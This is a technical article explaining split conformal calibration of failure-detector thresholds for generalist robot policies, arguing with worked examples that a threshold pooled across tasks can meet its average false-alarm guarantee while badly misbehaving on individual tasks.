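# Per-task versus pooled conformal calibration of robot failure detectors

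## How a failure score becomes an alarm threshold

A robot failure detector is a program that runs alongside a robot and raises an alarm when the robot's current attempt at a task seems to be going wrong. Many detectors reduce the attempt to one number, update it at every step, and raise the alarm when it crosses a threshold. Conformal calibration is a statistical method that chooses the threshold from a batch of past successful attempts, with a proven limit on how often later successful attempts will set off the alarm. Applying it is mostly routine for a robot that does a single task. When one detector serves many tasks, someone has to decide whether the tasks should share a threshold, and that decision changes what the limit means.

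The software that turns a robot's camera images into movements is its policy. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. One VLA usually handles many tasks, and a user can request a new one by writing a new instruction, but it performs better on some tasks than on others. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced the problem of monitoring many tasks with one detector, puts the success rates of contemporary VLAs at 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on unfamiliar ones. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) that a pretrained policy can also do well on some tasks and fail completely on others, with no sign of which tasks it will fail. Researchers therefore want an alarm that lets a person step in.

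A rollout is one complete run of a policy on one task, ending in success or failure. At each step, the detector outputs a failure score, which is higher when failure looks more likely. Detectors compute this score in very different ways. *SAFE* trains a small neural network on the VLA's internal activations, using rollouts labeled as successes or failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) requires no training. It makes several copies of the policy with small random changes to the weights, has each copy propose the next movements, and uses their disagreement as the score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of how the camera image changes during normal surgical tasks and scores each short stretch of video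 by how far it departs from that model.

Failure scores have no common scale. The *SAFE* detector alone has two versions, one with scores between 0 and 1 and one whose score accumulates over time and can approach the number of steps elapsed. Interpreting a score of 3 therefore requires knowing what scores successful rollouts normally get.

### Counting alarms by the rollout

Crossing the threshold at a single step is enough to interrupt a rollout that would have succeeded, so the useful error rates are computed over whole rollouts. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm at any step, and the detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which it does. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts the same way and takes the first alarm in a failed rollout as the moment of detection.

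A low false-alarm rate per step can still make an alarm useless over a whole rollout. If the score has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing the threshold at each step, independently of the other steps, a successful rollout of 300 steps has a 26% chance of a false alarm. Real scores are not independent from step to step, so the false-alarm rate per rollout is hard to calculate from the rate per step. This is another reason to treat the rollout as the unit.

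When the threshold is constant, calibration needs only the highest failure score from each rollout, called the rollout maximum. The detector raises an alarm during a rollout if and only if this maximum exceeds the threshold. The alarm comes no later than the step where the maximum occurs, but the maximum does not give the exact step. Thresholds that vary over the course of a rollout need a different summary of the scores.

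In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a separate percentile threshold at each timestep as an alternative to a constant threshold. They point out that their false-alarm bound covers the constant threshold but not the per-timestep ones. Their detector combines two scores and raises an alarm only when both are high. With constant thresholds, it caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful rollouts. Switching to per-timestep thresholds increased these rates to 91% and 35%, respectively.

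### Setting the threshold

The standard procedure is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. "Split" means that the data used to train the model are kept separate from the data used to calibrate it. The method is usually used to produce a set of plausible answers for each prediction, but failure detection needs only a cutoff that a new score will rarely exceed. The user first picks α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and then proceeds as follows.

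1. Fix the detector and collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training it. These are the calibration set.
2. Compute the maximum of each rollout.
3. Sort the n maxima from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Take the k-th smallest maximum as the threshold. If k is larger than n, set the threshold to infinity.

With 39 successful rollouts and a level of 10%, k = 40 × 0.90 = 36, so the threshold is the 36th smallest of the rollouts' maximum scores, which is also the fourth largest. If the four largest are 0.71, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.71. A new rollout that peaks at 0.75 sets off the alarm, while one that peaks at 0.69 does not.

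The "+1" in the formula matters at the small sample sizes common in robotics. With 20 successful rollouts and a level of 5%, the plain 95th percentile is the 19th smallest maximum, which a new successful rollout will exceed with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal formula gives k = ⌈19.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the largest maximum and the probability falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), another failure detector, uses the uncorrected percentile and therefore treats the level as approximate.

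The formula also shows when there is too little data. The threshold is finite only if α is at least 1/(n+1), so a level of 10% takes at least 9 successful rollouts, 5% takes 19, and 1% takes 99. With fewer rollouts the threshold is infinite, and the limit on false alarms holds only because the alarm never sounds. Huang and colleagues use the minimum of 19 successful rollouts per task at a level of 5%, so each threshold is the largest of the 19 maximum scores. Agia set a threshold at the 95th percentile of ten successful rollouts for a real robot that pushes a chair. With ten rollouts, the formula gives a finite threshold only at levels of at least 1/11, about 9%, so the 5% is a target without a guarantee. One of the ten successful test runs raised a false alarm, but ten runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

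### Why the bound holds

The proof needs only the assumption that the n calibration maxima and the maximum of the next successful rollout are exchangeable, meaning that reordering these n+1 numbers does not change their joint distribution. The next rollout's maximum is then equally likely to hold any position in the sorted list, with probability 1/(n+1) for each.

The newcomer causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the k-th smallest calibration maximum. To do that it must be larger than at least k of the old maxima, which puts it at position k+1 or higher in the joint list. There are n+1−k such positions, so

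P(false alarm) = (n+1−k)/(n+1) ≤ α.

The inequality follows because k is at least (n+1)(1−α). In the example there are 40 positions and the alarm sounds at positions 37 to 40, so the probability is 4/40, exactly the 10% the user asked for. If the threshold is infinite, the probability is zero.

The equality assumes that no two maxima tie. Marques (2023) derives the same exact value for this case in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) breaks ties by adding a little random noise, which keeps every position equally likely. Ties can only make false alarms rarer here, because a maximum that equals the threshold does not cross it. The two-sided version of the theorem in Angelopoulos and Bates implies that, without ties, the false-alarm probability falls short of α by less than 1/(n+1).

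The argument relies on exchangeability, and uses no fact about the robot, the shape of the score's distribution or the quality of the detector. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) identifies it as the property that the method fundamentally requires. The steps inside a rollout are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes for its two-armed robots that only the rollouts have to be exchangeable once a single number summarises each one.

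According to Ward and colleagues, the guarantee can break when hardware wears, sensors drift, or the surroundings or operator behaviour change. The threshold also depends on the source of the calibration data. Huang and colleagues compared human demonstrations with the policy's own successful rollouts and found that the typical maximum score was 2.2 to 8.4% lower for the policy, with a narrower spread. Demonstrations are easier to get because they already exist, but a threshold based on them would reflect the scores of human operators rather than those of the policy.

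Römer, Kobras and colleagues measured a 13% false-alarm rate with constant thresholds, averaged over target levels from 1% to 10%. They regard this as in line with their bound, but it is higher than every level they asked for. Several departures from the theorem could account for this. They included deliberately altered scenes in the evaluation, they used the same successful rollouts both to train one of the two scores and to set the thresholds, and they had only ten such rollouts for two real-world tasks. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees the level a user chooses only when its conditions hold.

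### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only successful rollouts, so a detector can satisfy it without being able to tell failures from successes. If the score were random noise, calibration would still hold false alarms to the chosen level, but the detector would flag failures at about the same rate as successes. Huang and colleagues found a score that came close to this. They calibrated several scores on the same successful rollouts at a level of 5% and tested them on 80 successful and 320 failed rollouts. One score, the uncertainty of their video model as seen from a fixed camera, raised false alarms in 1.2% of successes and caught 1.6% of failures, five in all. Their main score, computed from a camera on the robot's wrist, had a slightly higher false-alarm rate of 2.5% but caught 95.6% of failures. A guarantee on detection would need a calibration set of failed rollouts, as Agia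 notes, and these are often dangerous or expensive to collect.

The probability in the bound is also an average over calibration sets, covering the whole procedure of drawing n successful rollouts, setting a threshold and then drawing one more. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that the probability is not conditional on the n observations in hand. Somebody who has already calibrated has one particular threshold, and the actual false-alarm rate varies widely from one threshold to another when n is small. In the surgical experiments, one of the weaker scores raised a false alarm in 4 of 20 successful runs of a tissue-retraction task at a nominal level of 5%, which the theorem allows. A different set of 19 calibration rollouts might have given a higher threshold and fewer alarms.

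Because the calibration set contains only successes, the guarantee bounds the probability of an alarm given that the rollout succeeds, but it is not conditional on the task. Calibrating on successes and failures together would limit the overall alarm rate, which is of little use because a policy that fails half the time should set off many alarms.

For a detector with one task this makes no difference. With several, two promises come apart. Write M for the maximum of the next rollout and q for the threshold. The marginal guarantee is

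P(M > q | success) ≤ α,

where the task of the next rollout is itself a matter of chance, so that the bound holds on average over tasks as well as over rollouts and calibration sets. The task-conditional guarantee is

P(M > q | success, task g) ≤ α for every task g,

which holds for each named task taken alone. If it holds for every task, the marginal guarantee follows for any mixture of those tasks. The reverse does not follow, because an average can stay below α while some of its parts exceed it.

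Each guarantee uses the same sorting and counting but a different set of rollouts. Lee and Har take five successful rollouts from each of ten simulated tasks and set one threshold on all 50, which is pooled calibration. Huang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task using only that task's successes, which is per-task calibration, also known as Mondrian calibration. Hierarchical calibration is for a task that has no rollouts yet. It treats the known tasks as random draws from a wider population of tasks and sets a threshold for the next draw. All three methods require a judgement about which rollouts count as exchangeable with the next one, because the theorem assumes exchangeability and cannot establish it.

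## How a pooled threshold can be right on average and wrong on single tasks

Pooled calibration gives only the marginal guarantee, which holds on average over tasks. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right 95% of the time on average over all patients. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%. Similarly, a pooled threshold can meet its target overall while raising false alarms in a large share of one task's successful rollouts.

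### What the average implies for each task

Number the tasks k = 1, 2, 3 and so on (this k has nothing to do with the rank k used to pick a threshold). Let w_k be task k's share of all successful rollouts, and FPR_k the false-alarm rate on task k, averaged over calibration sets as before. Every successful rollout belongs to exactly one task, so the overall false-alarm rate is the weighted average of the task rates, and the marginal guarantee becomes

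Σ w_k · FPR_k ≤ α.

No term in this sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed α. Dividing by the weight gives

FPR_k ≤ α / w_k.

Barber and colleagues prove the general version, which holds for any group that makes up at least a given share of the population. The marginal guarantee alone gives no stronger bound for a single task, because all the false alarms could fall on that task. With ten equally weighted tasks and a level of 5%, one task could have a false-alarm rate of 50% if the other nine had no false alarms.

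The bound gets weaker as the number of tasks grows. *SAFE* includes a real-robot dataset with 13 tasks and 30 successful rollouts per task. If all 13 tasks shared one threshold at a level of 5%, the guarantee would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 65% on any one of them. At a level of 10%, the bound would be 130%, which rules out nothing. In general, the guarantee gives a task no protection if the task's share of the successes is α or less. When tasks have equal shares and α is 5%, this happens with 20 or more tasks.

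### Tasks that often fail get little weight

The weights are shares of successful rollouts, not of attempts. If the robot attempts every task equally often, a task's weight is proportional to its success rate. The simulated WidowX arm in *SAFE* attempted four tasks 100 times each, with these results:

| Task | Successes | Share of all successes | Largest false-alarm rate allowed at α = 5% | Share of all failures |
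|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant in basket | 88 | 34.6% | 14.4% | 8.2% |
| Put spoon on towel | 79 | 31.1% | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| Put carrot on plate | 44 | 17.3% | 28.9% | 38.4% |
| Stack cubes | 43 | 16.9% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

The bounds in the table assume a calibration set with all four tasks in these proportions. *SAFE* holds out one task and calibrates on about a third of the rollouts from the other three, so the exact bounds for its detectors would differ.

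The carrot and cube tasks account for 77% of the failures but only 34% of the successes. An alarm would be most useful on these tasks, yet they have the least influence on the threshold and the loosest limit on false alarms. In a more extreme case, a policy might succeed 95% of the time on nine tasks and 5% of the time on a tenth. The tenth task would supply 0.6% of the successes, and false alarms on all of them would add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate.

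The weights also depend on how the calibration set was built. *SAFE* collected 30 successes for each real-robot task, which gives every task the same weight however often the policy succeeds at it. The marginal guarantee then applies to a robot whose successes are spread evenly over the tasks. If they are spread differently in deployment, even the overall false-alarm rate can exceed the target level.

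### Ten tasks with one threshold

The bound gives the worst case for a single task, but the actual size of the problem depends on the scores. Suppose, for example, that ten tasks have equal numbers of successful rollouts. The maximum scores of these rollouts are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every task, with mean 0 in nine tasks and mean 2 in the tenth. Suppose also that the calibration set is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

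The pooled threshold q at a level of 5% solves

0.9 · P(Z > q) + 0.1 · P(Z > q − 2) = 0.05,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is q ≈ 2.27. On each of the nine tasks, 1.2% of successful rollouts exceed this threshold. On the tenth, 39% do. The average is 5%, exactly as promised, but 79% of all false alarms come from the one task that supplies 10% of the successes.

The pooled threshold also makes the detector miss more failures on the nine tasks. Suppose that within every task the maxima of failed rollouts follow the same distribution as those of successful ones, shifted up by 2.5. Separate thresholds would then be 1.64 for each of the nine tasks and 3.64 for the tenth, and the detector would catch 80% of failures on every task. The pooled threshold of 2.27 is too low for the tenth task, where the detector catches 99% of failures but interrupts two in five successes. It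 is too high for the other nine, where the share of missed failures doubles from 20% to 41%, although these tasks would seem to be doing well if judged only by false alarms. If failures are equally common on all ten tasks, the overall detection rate drops from 80% to 63%, with no change in the overall false-alarm rate.

The effect grows with the distance between the tenth task and the rest:

| Mean of successful maxima on the tenth task | Pooled threshold | False alarms, nine tasks | False alarms, tenth task | Failures caught, nine tasks | Failures caught, tenth task |
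|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 3.3% | 20% | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% | 59% | 99% |
| 3 | 3.03 | 0.1% | 49% | 30% | 99% |

When the tenth task has a mean of 3, its false-alarm rate is already close to the 50% that the bound allows, and the detector misses 70% of the failures on the other tasks. Raising that mean further would bring the tenth task's false-alarm rate arbitrarily close to 50%.

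The outlier can also be a task with unusually low scores. If the tenth task's mean is −2 instead of 2, the pooled threshold is 1.59, and the nine ordinary tasks are barely affected, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6% and a detection rate of 82%. On the tenth task, the detector raises almost no false alarms but catches only 14% of failures. This is arguably the more dangerous case, because an operator will soon notice an alarm that keeps interrupting good rollouts but may assume that a silent one means the rollouts are succeeding.

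The false-alarm rate on the tenth task, which has a mean of 2, gets worse if the policy succeeds at it half as often as at the others. The task's weight falls from 10% to 5.3%, the pooled threshold falls to 1.97, and the task's false-alarm rate rises from 39% to 51%. The overall false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of tasks after calibration. With the original threshold of 2.27, a robot that gets half its successes from the tenth task would have an overall rate of 20%, four times the intended level.

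Calibrating the pooled threshold at a stricter level can limit false alarms on a single task, but it can also make the detector miss most failures on the others. If the pooled false-alarm rate is at most α·w_k, the bound guarantees a rate of at most α on task k. For a task with a tenth of the successes, guaranteeing 5% therefore requires calibrating at 0.5%. Barber and colleagues call this solution unsatisfactory because its predictions are so cautious that they are of little use. In the ten-task example, a level of 0.5% gives a pooled threshold of 3.66. The tenth task then has 4.9% false alarms and 80% of its failures are caught, but the share of failures caught on the other nine tasks drops to 12%. A level of 0.5% also requires at least 199 successful rollouts for a finite threshold.

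Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do essentially better if it must protect every possible group of a given size, including groups nobody has named in advance. A robot's tasks are usually a short list that the user knows, so this result does not rule out a better solution for them.

### Why successful rollouts score differently from task to task

The example assumes that one task has higher scores than the rest. We can expect this of real detectors for several reasons, although the link between each reason and false alarms is mostly an inference from how the scores work.

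One reason is that tasks differ in length. The real-robot tasks in *SAFE* range from 200 steps, for pressing a button or closing a drawer, to 500 steps, for unfolding a cloth. A longer rollout gives the score more chances to reach a high value. If scores were independent from step to step and 5% of successful 200-step rollouts crossed a constant threshold, 12% of successful 500-step rollouts would cross it.

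Length matters even more if the score is a running sum, as it is in SAFE-MLP, one version of the *SAFE* detector. Each step adds a number between 0 and 1, so the sum never falls and the rollout maximum is the final score. If the numbers average 0.05 in successful rollouts, a sum of 200 terms ends at 10 and a sum of 500 terms ends at 25. A constant threshold of 15 would then raise a false alarm on the 500-step rollout but not on the 200-step one. The score does not always keep rising, however. In two successful real-robot rollouts shown in *SAFE*, it stopped rising once the robot had finished the task. *SAFE* also uses a threshold that changes during the rollout, which should offset part of the effect. It reports no false-alarm rates by task, so how much of the effect remains is unknown.

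The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, while failures run until the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* therefore cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one when it compares detectors on this benchmark. This removes length differences within each task but leaves those between tasks.

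Rollout length can also vary a lot within a task. In one real-robot task in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), the robot has to put all the red cubes on the table into a drawer, and the number of cubes changes between rollouts. The researchers use constant thresholds because they consider time-dependent ones unsuitable for rollouts of such different lengths.

Scores also differ between tasks because some involve more contact or precision than others. A typical VLA plans a short series of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again. One of the two scores in *VLA-FAIL* measures how far each new plan departs from the unused part of the previous one. Seligmann and colleagues divide this mismatch by the robot's speed, because an error of the same size matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. Without the division, a task with large, quick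 movements could score higher than one in which the robot carefully stacks two blocks, even if the policy were equally reliable on both. Dividing by speed would let noise inflate the score of a robot that is hardly moving, so they also set a minimum for the speed used in the division.

Their experiments suggest that a common scale is useful. In simulation, they evaluated groups of tasks together. On a varied group of long tasks, the correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a score separates failures from successes, from 0.75 to 0.96 for one of two VLAs. On the real robot, where they evaluated each task separately, the correction made little difference. One would expect this if much of the benefit came from making different tasks comparable. But simulated and real robots differ in other ways, including sensor noise, and the correction may also help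 within a single task.

Scores can also differ because some tasks are harder. *SAFE* notes that successful rollouts may show subtle signs of failure. For example, a robot may drop an object, pick it up again and finish the task. A good detector will give this successful rollout a high score before the robot recovers. Such recoveries are presumably more common on tasks that the policy often fails. If so, the successes with the highest scores tend to come from the tasks with the smallest weights, and a pooled threshold is especially likely to be wrong for those tasks.

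Finally, many scores measure how unfamiliar a situation is. The other score in *VLA-FAIL* is the distance between the policy's internal features and those it produced on its training data. Seligmann and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to failure. A task that resembles little in the training data could therefore get high scores even when the policy does it well. On a familiar task, successes would have low scores, but failures might too, and they could then stay below a threshold that less familiar tasks had raised.

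### When the gap disappears, and why overall figures miss it

A pooled threshold gives every task the same false-alarm rate if the same share of each task's successful rollouts scores above it. For this to hold at every false-alarm level a user might choose, the score distributions of the tasks' successful rollouts must have the same upper tail. The rest of each distribution doesn't matter, because users wouldn't set a threshold there.

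A pooled threshold can produce different false-alarm rates across tasks even when their average scores are equal. Suppose the maximum scores of successful runs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 on all ten tasks, but the standard deviation is 2 on the tenth task and 1 on the others. The pooled 5% threshold is then 1.81, and the false-alarm rates are 3.5% on the first nine tasks and 18% on the tenth. Subtracting each task's average score before pooling would not change these rates, since the averages are already equal. Even if the false-alarm rates were equal, detection rates could still differ between tasks because they depend on the scores of failed runs.

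Differences between tasks don't show up in the overall false-alarm rate, because pooled calibration keeps that rate at the chosen level. In the ten-task example, the overall rate is 5% with per-task thresholds, where every task has a 5% rate, and also with a pooled threshold, where one task has a 39% rate.

Real robots produce gaps that are just as large. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) tested several detectors on an arm that had to place an object in a bowl, pour a ball out of a cup and set a fallen cup upright. One detector, which scores how unfamiliar the scene looks, raised false alarms in 21 of 43 successful rollouts. By task, the counts were 1 of 13, 2 of 12 and 18 of 18. On the last task it also flagged all 42 failures, so its alarm did not distinguish failures from successes. None of the three tasks shows the mediocre performance suggested by the overall rates of 48.8%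 false alarms and 56.3% detection.

The counts are small, so smaller differences between tasks could easily be luck. Another detector in the same experiment, based on how widely the policy's possible actions spread, had an overall false-alarm rate of 16.3%, with 3 false alarms in 13 rollouts on one task, 3 in 12 on another and 1 in 18 on the third. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 12 runs from about 5% to 57%. For the first detector's 18 false alarms in 18 rollouts on the fallen cup, the interval starts at 81%, so chance cannot explain that result. Pooling may not explain it either, because Schneider and colleagues set their thresholds using human demonstrations and deliberately altered some of the test scenes, and either of these could make false alarms more common on one task than on another.

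Another common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. *SAFE* computes it from rollout maxima and uses it as one of its two main measures. The AUROC involves no threshold, so it allows a fair comparison of scores before a calibration method is chosen, but it cannot show what happens when tasks share a threshold. In the ten-task example, the AUROC is 0.96 within every task, since adding 2 to all the scores of a task leaves their order unchanged. Pooling the rollouts of all ten tasks lowers it only to 0.94, assuming equal numbers of failures per task. Both values are high, even though the detector with the pooled threshold interrupts 39% of the successes on one task and misses 41% of the failures on the others.

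Finding such a gap requires counting false alarms and missed failures separately for each task, which takes a fair amount of data. Even if a detector raises no false alarms in 30 successful test rollouts of a task, its true false-alarm rate on that task could plausibly be almost 10%.

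## The case for one threshold across all tasks

People will ask a generalist robot to do tasks for which nobody has calibrated a failure detector, and they won't run each new task dozens of times first to collect successes. *SAFE* builds one detector for many tasks because collecting rollouts and training a detector for every new task would be impractical. A pooled threshold may not suit a new task, but it is available from the first attempt, when no task-specific threshold exists yet.

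A pooled threshold also works without identifying which task the robot is doing. Separate thresholds require matching each instruction to a task in the calibration set. That is easy in a benchmark with ten fixed instructions, but a person at home might say "clear the table", which could cover several calibrated tasks or none. A wrong match would apply a threshold calibrated for a different task.

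The third advantage of pooling is that it provides more calibration data. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA called π0-FAST 50 times on each of ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator. It succeeded 306 times, but only 15 and 17 times on two of the tasks and once on a third, putting two moka pots on a stove. Even if every rollout were used for calibration, these three tasks would each have fewer than the 19 successes required for a level of 5%, whereas the pool of 306 would allow a level as low as 0.33%. Pooling adds no information about the moka pot task, though, and that task's one success would have almost no influence on the pooled threshold.

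Pooling is of little use unless a score means roughly the same thing on every task, so the case for it depends on a detector being able to learn such a score.

### One score trained on many tasks

At each step, *SAFE* condenses the activations from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA turns them into movements, into one vector. A network with one or two layers computes a failure score from the vectors so far, without a task label. It trains on successes and failures from several tasks at once. Each step is labeled with its rollout's final outcome, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. Training typically takes less than a minute, and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

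The idea came from plots of these activations. When π0-FAST was failing in LIBERO, its activations moved into the same region of the plot whatever the task, and *SAFE* calls this region the "failure zone". In one rollout, the activations started outside the zone and entered it after the robot dropped a pot. If failures on all tasks end up in this zone, it makes sense to score activations by how close they are to it and to use one threshold for every task.

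π0, a related VLA, also shows such a zone in the same simulator, but not every policy does. *SAFE* links the zone to the way these policies usually fail there, with unstable movements that take the arm out of the camera's view. OpenVLA, another VLA, tends to freeze in various positions instead, and its failures form many small clusters. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the plot did not clearly separate failures from successes, perhaps because failures on such varied tasks have less in common. A two-dimensional plot can hide structure, and one version of *SAFE* still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the real arm's seen tasks. But the evidence for a common zone is weakest on the real arm, where the tasks are most realistic.

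Training a detector can make the shared failure region clearer. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) plotted three sets of features for OpenVLA rollouts in LIBERO. Features from a general-purpose vision model grouped mainly by task, with successes and failures of the same task close together. OpenVLA's own activations showed little separation by outcome. Only the features of a detector trained on labeled successes and failures formed a failure region shared across tasks.

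In LIBERO, *SAFE* sets aside three of the ten tasks as unseen, trains on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven, and calibrates on the successes among the remaining 40%. OpenVLA succeeds in about 54% of its rollouts, which leaves roughly 75 successes for calibration, or 11 per task. *SAFE* also uses the held-out 40% to choose the detector's settings, although the theorem requires a detector fixed before calibration. The chosen settings may suit these rollouts slightly better than new ones, so false alarms could be somewhat more common than the level implies. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing settings on a separate set.

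### A threshold that changes over time

*SAFE* varies its threshold over time to follow the usual course of the score, because a score that is normal while the robot is closing its gripper might be alarming while the arm is still approaching. It sets the threshold with functional conformal prediction, which treats the whole score curve of a rollout as one observation.

1. Split the calibration successes at random into two parts. Liu and colleagues put 30% in the first part and 70% in the second, following *SAFE*'s published code.
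2. From the first part, compute the mean score μ_t and a measure of spread σ_t at every step t.
3. For each of the m rollouts in the second part, compute the largest scaled deviation, R = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t, where s_t is the score at step t.
4. Sort the m values of R and take the k-th smallest as q, with k = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉.
5. In a new rollout, raise an alarm at the first step where s_t exceeds μ_t + qσ_t.

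The curve μ_t + qσ_t is the upper edge of a band, and the alarm sounds when the score rises above it. With the 50 calibration successes that Liu and colleagues use for LIBERO, 15 would set the mean μ_t and spread σ_t, and the other 35 would set q. At a level of 10%, k = ⌈36 × 0.9⌉ = 33, so q is the third largest of the 35 deviations. If q is 2.4, a step with mean 0.20 and spread 0.05 has a threshold of 0.32, and a later step with mean 0.40 and spread 0.10 has a threshold of 0.64. A score of 0.5 would set off the alarm at the earlier step but not at the later one.

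The proof is the same as for a constant threshold, with R in place of the rollout maximum. The mean and spread come from other rollouts, so the new rollout's R is exchangeable with the m calibration values, and an alarm occurs exactly when that R exceeds q. The bound therefore covers the whole rollout, which separate percentiles for each timestep do not guarantee. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches with OpenVLA. Averaged over several levels, balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm) was 0.74 for the band and 0.62 for separate percentiles, although the separate percentiles raised alarms earlier.

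A pooled band adjusts for time but not for the task, because its mean and spread at each step are computed over all tasks together. Suppose two equally common tasks have successful rollouts that average 0.2 and 0.6 at some step, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pooled mean is 0.4 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.22. If q is 1.3, the threshold is 0.69. In units of each task's own standard deviation, that is 4.9 above the first task's mean but only 0.9 above the second's.

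Even the correction for time is imperfect when tasks differ in length, because the pooled mean at a given step combines different stages of the tasks. Step 150, for example, comes near the end of a short task and early in a long one. Liu and colleagues also tried measuring time as a fraction of the rollout, which raised balanced accuracy from 0.65 to 0.74 with OpenVLA but only from 0.83 to 0.84 with π0. A robot can compute that fraction during a rollout only if the length is known in advance.

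### What the 2026 detectors changed

Several detectors from 2026 keep this method and try to improve the score. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that *SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, including early steps where the robot was doing fine. Their detector also learns from final outcomes alone, but it concentrates during training on the steps that best distinguish failures from successes. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, address the same problem by having people mark the start of the failure in a small share of the training rollouts. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues use camera images and the robot's planned movements to predict what will happen next, then score the prediction. They don't need the VLA's activations.

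| Source | Successes used to set the band | Levels (α) in the main results | Main measure at those levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Held-out successes from all seen tasks | Range of levels | Balanced accuracy and detection time |
| Park and colleagues | One set for a detector shared by all tasks | Average over 15%, 20% and 25% | Balanced accuracy |
| Ma and colleagues | Held-out successes from three seen tasks | 15 levels from 2% to 90% | Balanced accuracy, counted by timestep |
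| Zhang and colleagues | A random share of all tasks' rollouts, shuffled together | Best of 15 levels from 2% to 90% | Balanced accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 successes for ten LIBERO tasks | Average over five levels from 5% to 25% | Accuracy with a bonus for early alarms |

All five papers appear to pool tasks for calibration in simulation. On a real robot, Liu and colleagues train and calibrate a separate detector for each of three tasks. None of the papers reports per-task false-alarm rates for a pooled threshold in its main results.

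### Using the level as a dial

Zhang and colleagues choose the level α to maximize balanced accuracy, not to limit false alarms. For each detector and benchmark, they try 15 levels and keep the one that scores highest. Their main detector ended up with a level of 2% on two simulated benchmarks and 20% on the third, a set of long household tasks.

A user who does this no longer decides how many false alarms to accept. The balanced accuracy on the household tasks was 0.78, which is consistent with detectors that an operator would regard as very different. A detector could reach it with 20% false alarms and 76% detection, with 2% and 58%, or with 40% and 96%.

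Balanced accuracy also gives one percentage point of false alarms the same weight as one point of missed failures, regardless of how often the policy fails or how serious a failure is. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts, and its detector raises false alarms on 20% of successes and catches 76% of failures. The operator gets 18 false alarms and about 8 correct ones, and may soon start ignoring both.

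The nominal level can also stop describing the false-alarm rate when it is used only as a tuning setting. Judging by how Zhang and colleagues split their data, the band for LIBERO rests on about 25 successful rollouts, while a 2% level needs at least 49. Their formula uses the plain percentile, which cannot be higher than the largest of the 25 deviations, and a new success would exceed that maximum with probability 1/26, or 3.8%. On another benchmark, with about ten calibration successes, the same reasoning gives 9%. The true rates are probably higher still, because the mean and spread come from the same rollouts as the percentile, which makes those rollouts look more typical than new ones. These errors matter little if "2%" is just a label for the strictest setting, but as a limit on false alarms it is too low by a factor of about two on LIBERO and more than four on the other benchmark.

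Sweeping α is a legitimate way to compare detectors because it shows how much accuracy each one gives up for earlier alarms. A user can still calibrate the chosen detector properly afterwards. *SAFE* also plots overall detection and false-alarm rates against α, so readers can compare the nominal false-alarm rate with the observed one. Accuracy averaged over several values of α does not allow this comparison.

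Liu and colleagues publish some counts at a single level, which show another way the nominal rate can be misleading. Their system has two scores, each with its own band, and sounds the alarm if either score leaves its band. With both bands set at 15%, the limit on their combined false-alarm rate is 30%. In one run with OpenVLA, each score alone raised false alarms in 17 to 19% of 75 successes, and together they did so in 28%. With π0, the combined figure was 3 of 90.

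### Whether a better score would make tasks alike

If one task's successes score unusually high, a shared threshold suits neither that task nor the others. Defenders of pooling can reply that the score is faulty and should be fixed. A better score catches more failures and helps all tasks, including those that have no rollouts yet, while a separate threshold helps only the task it was calibrated for.

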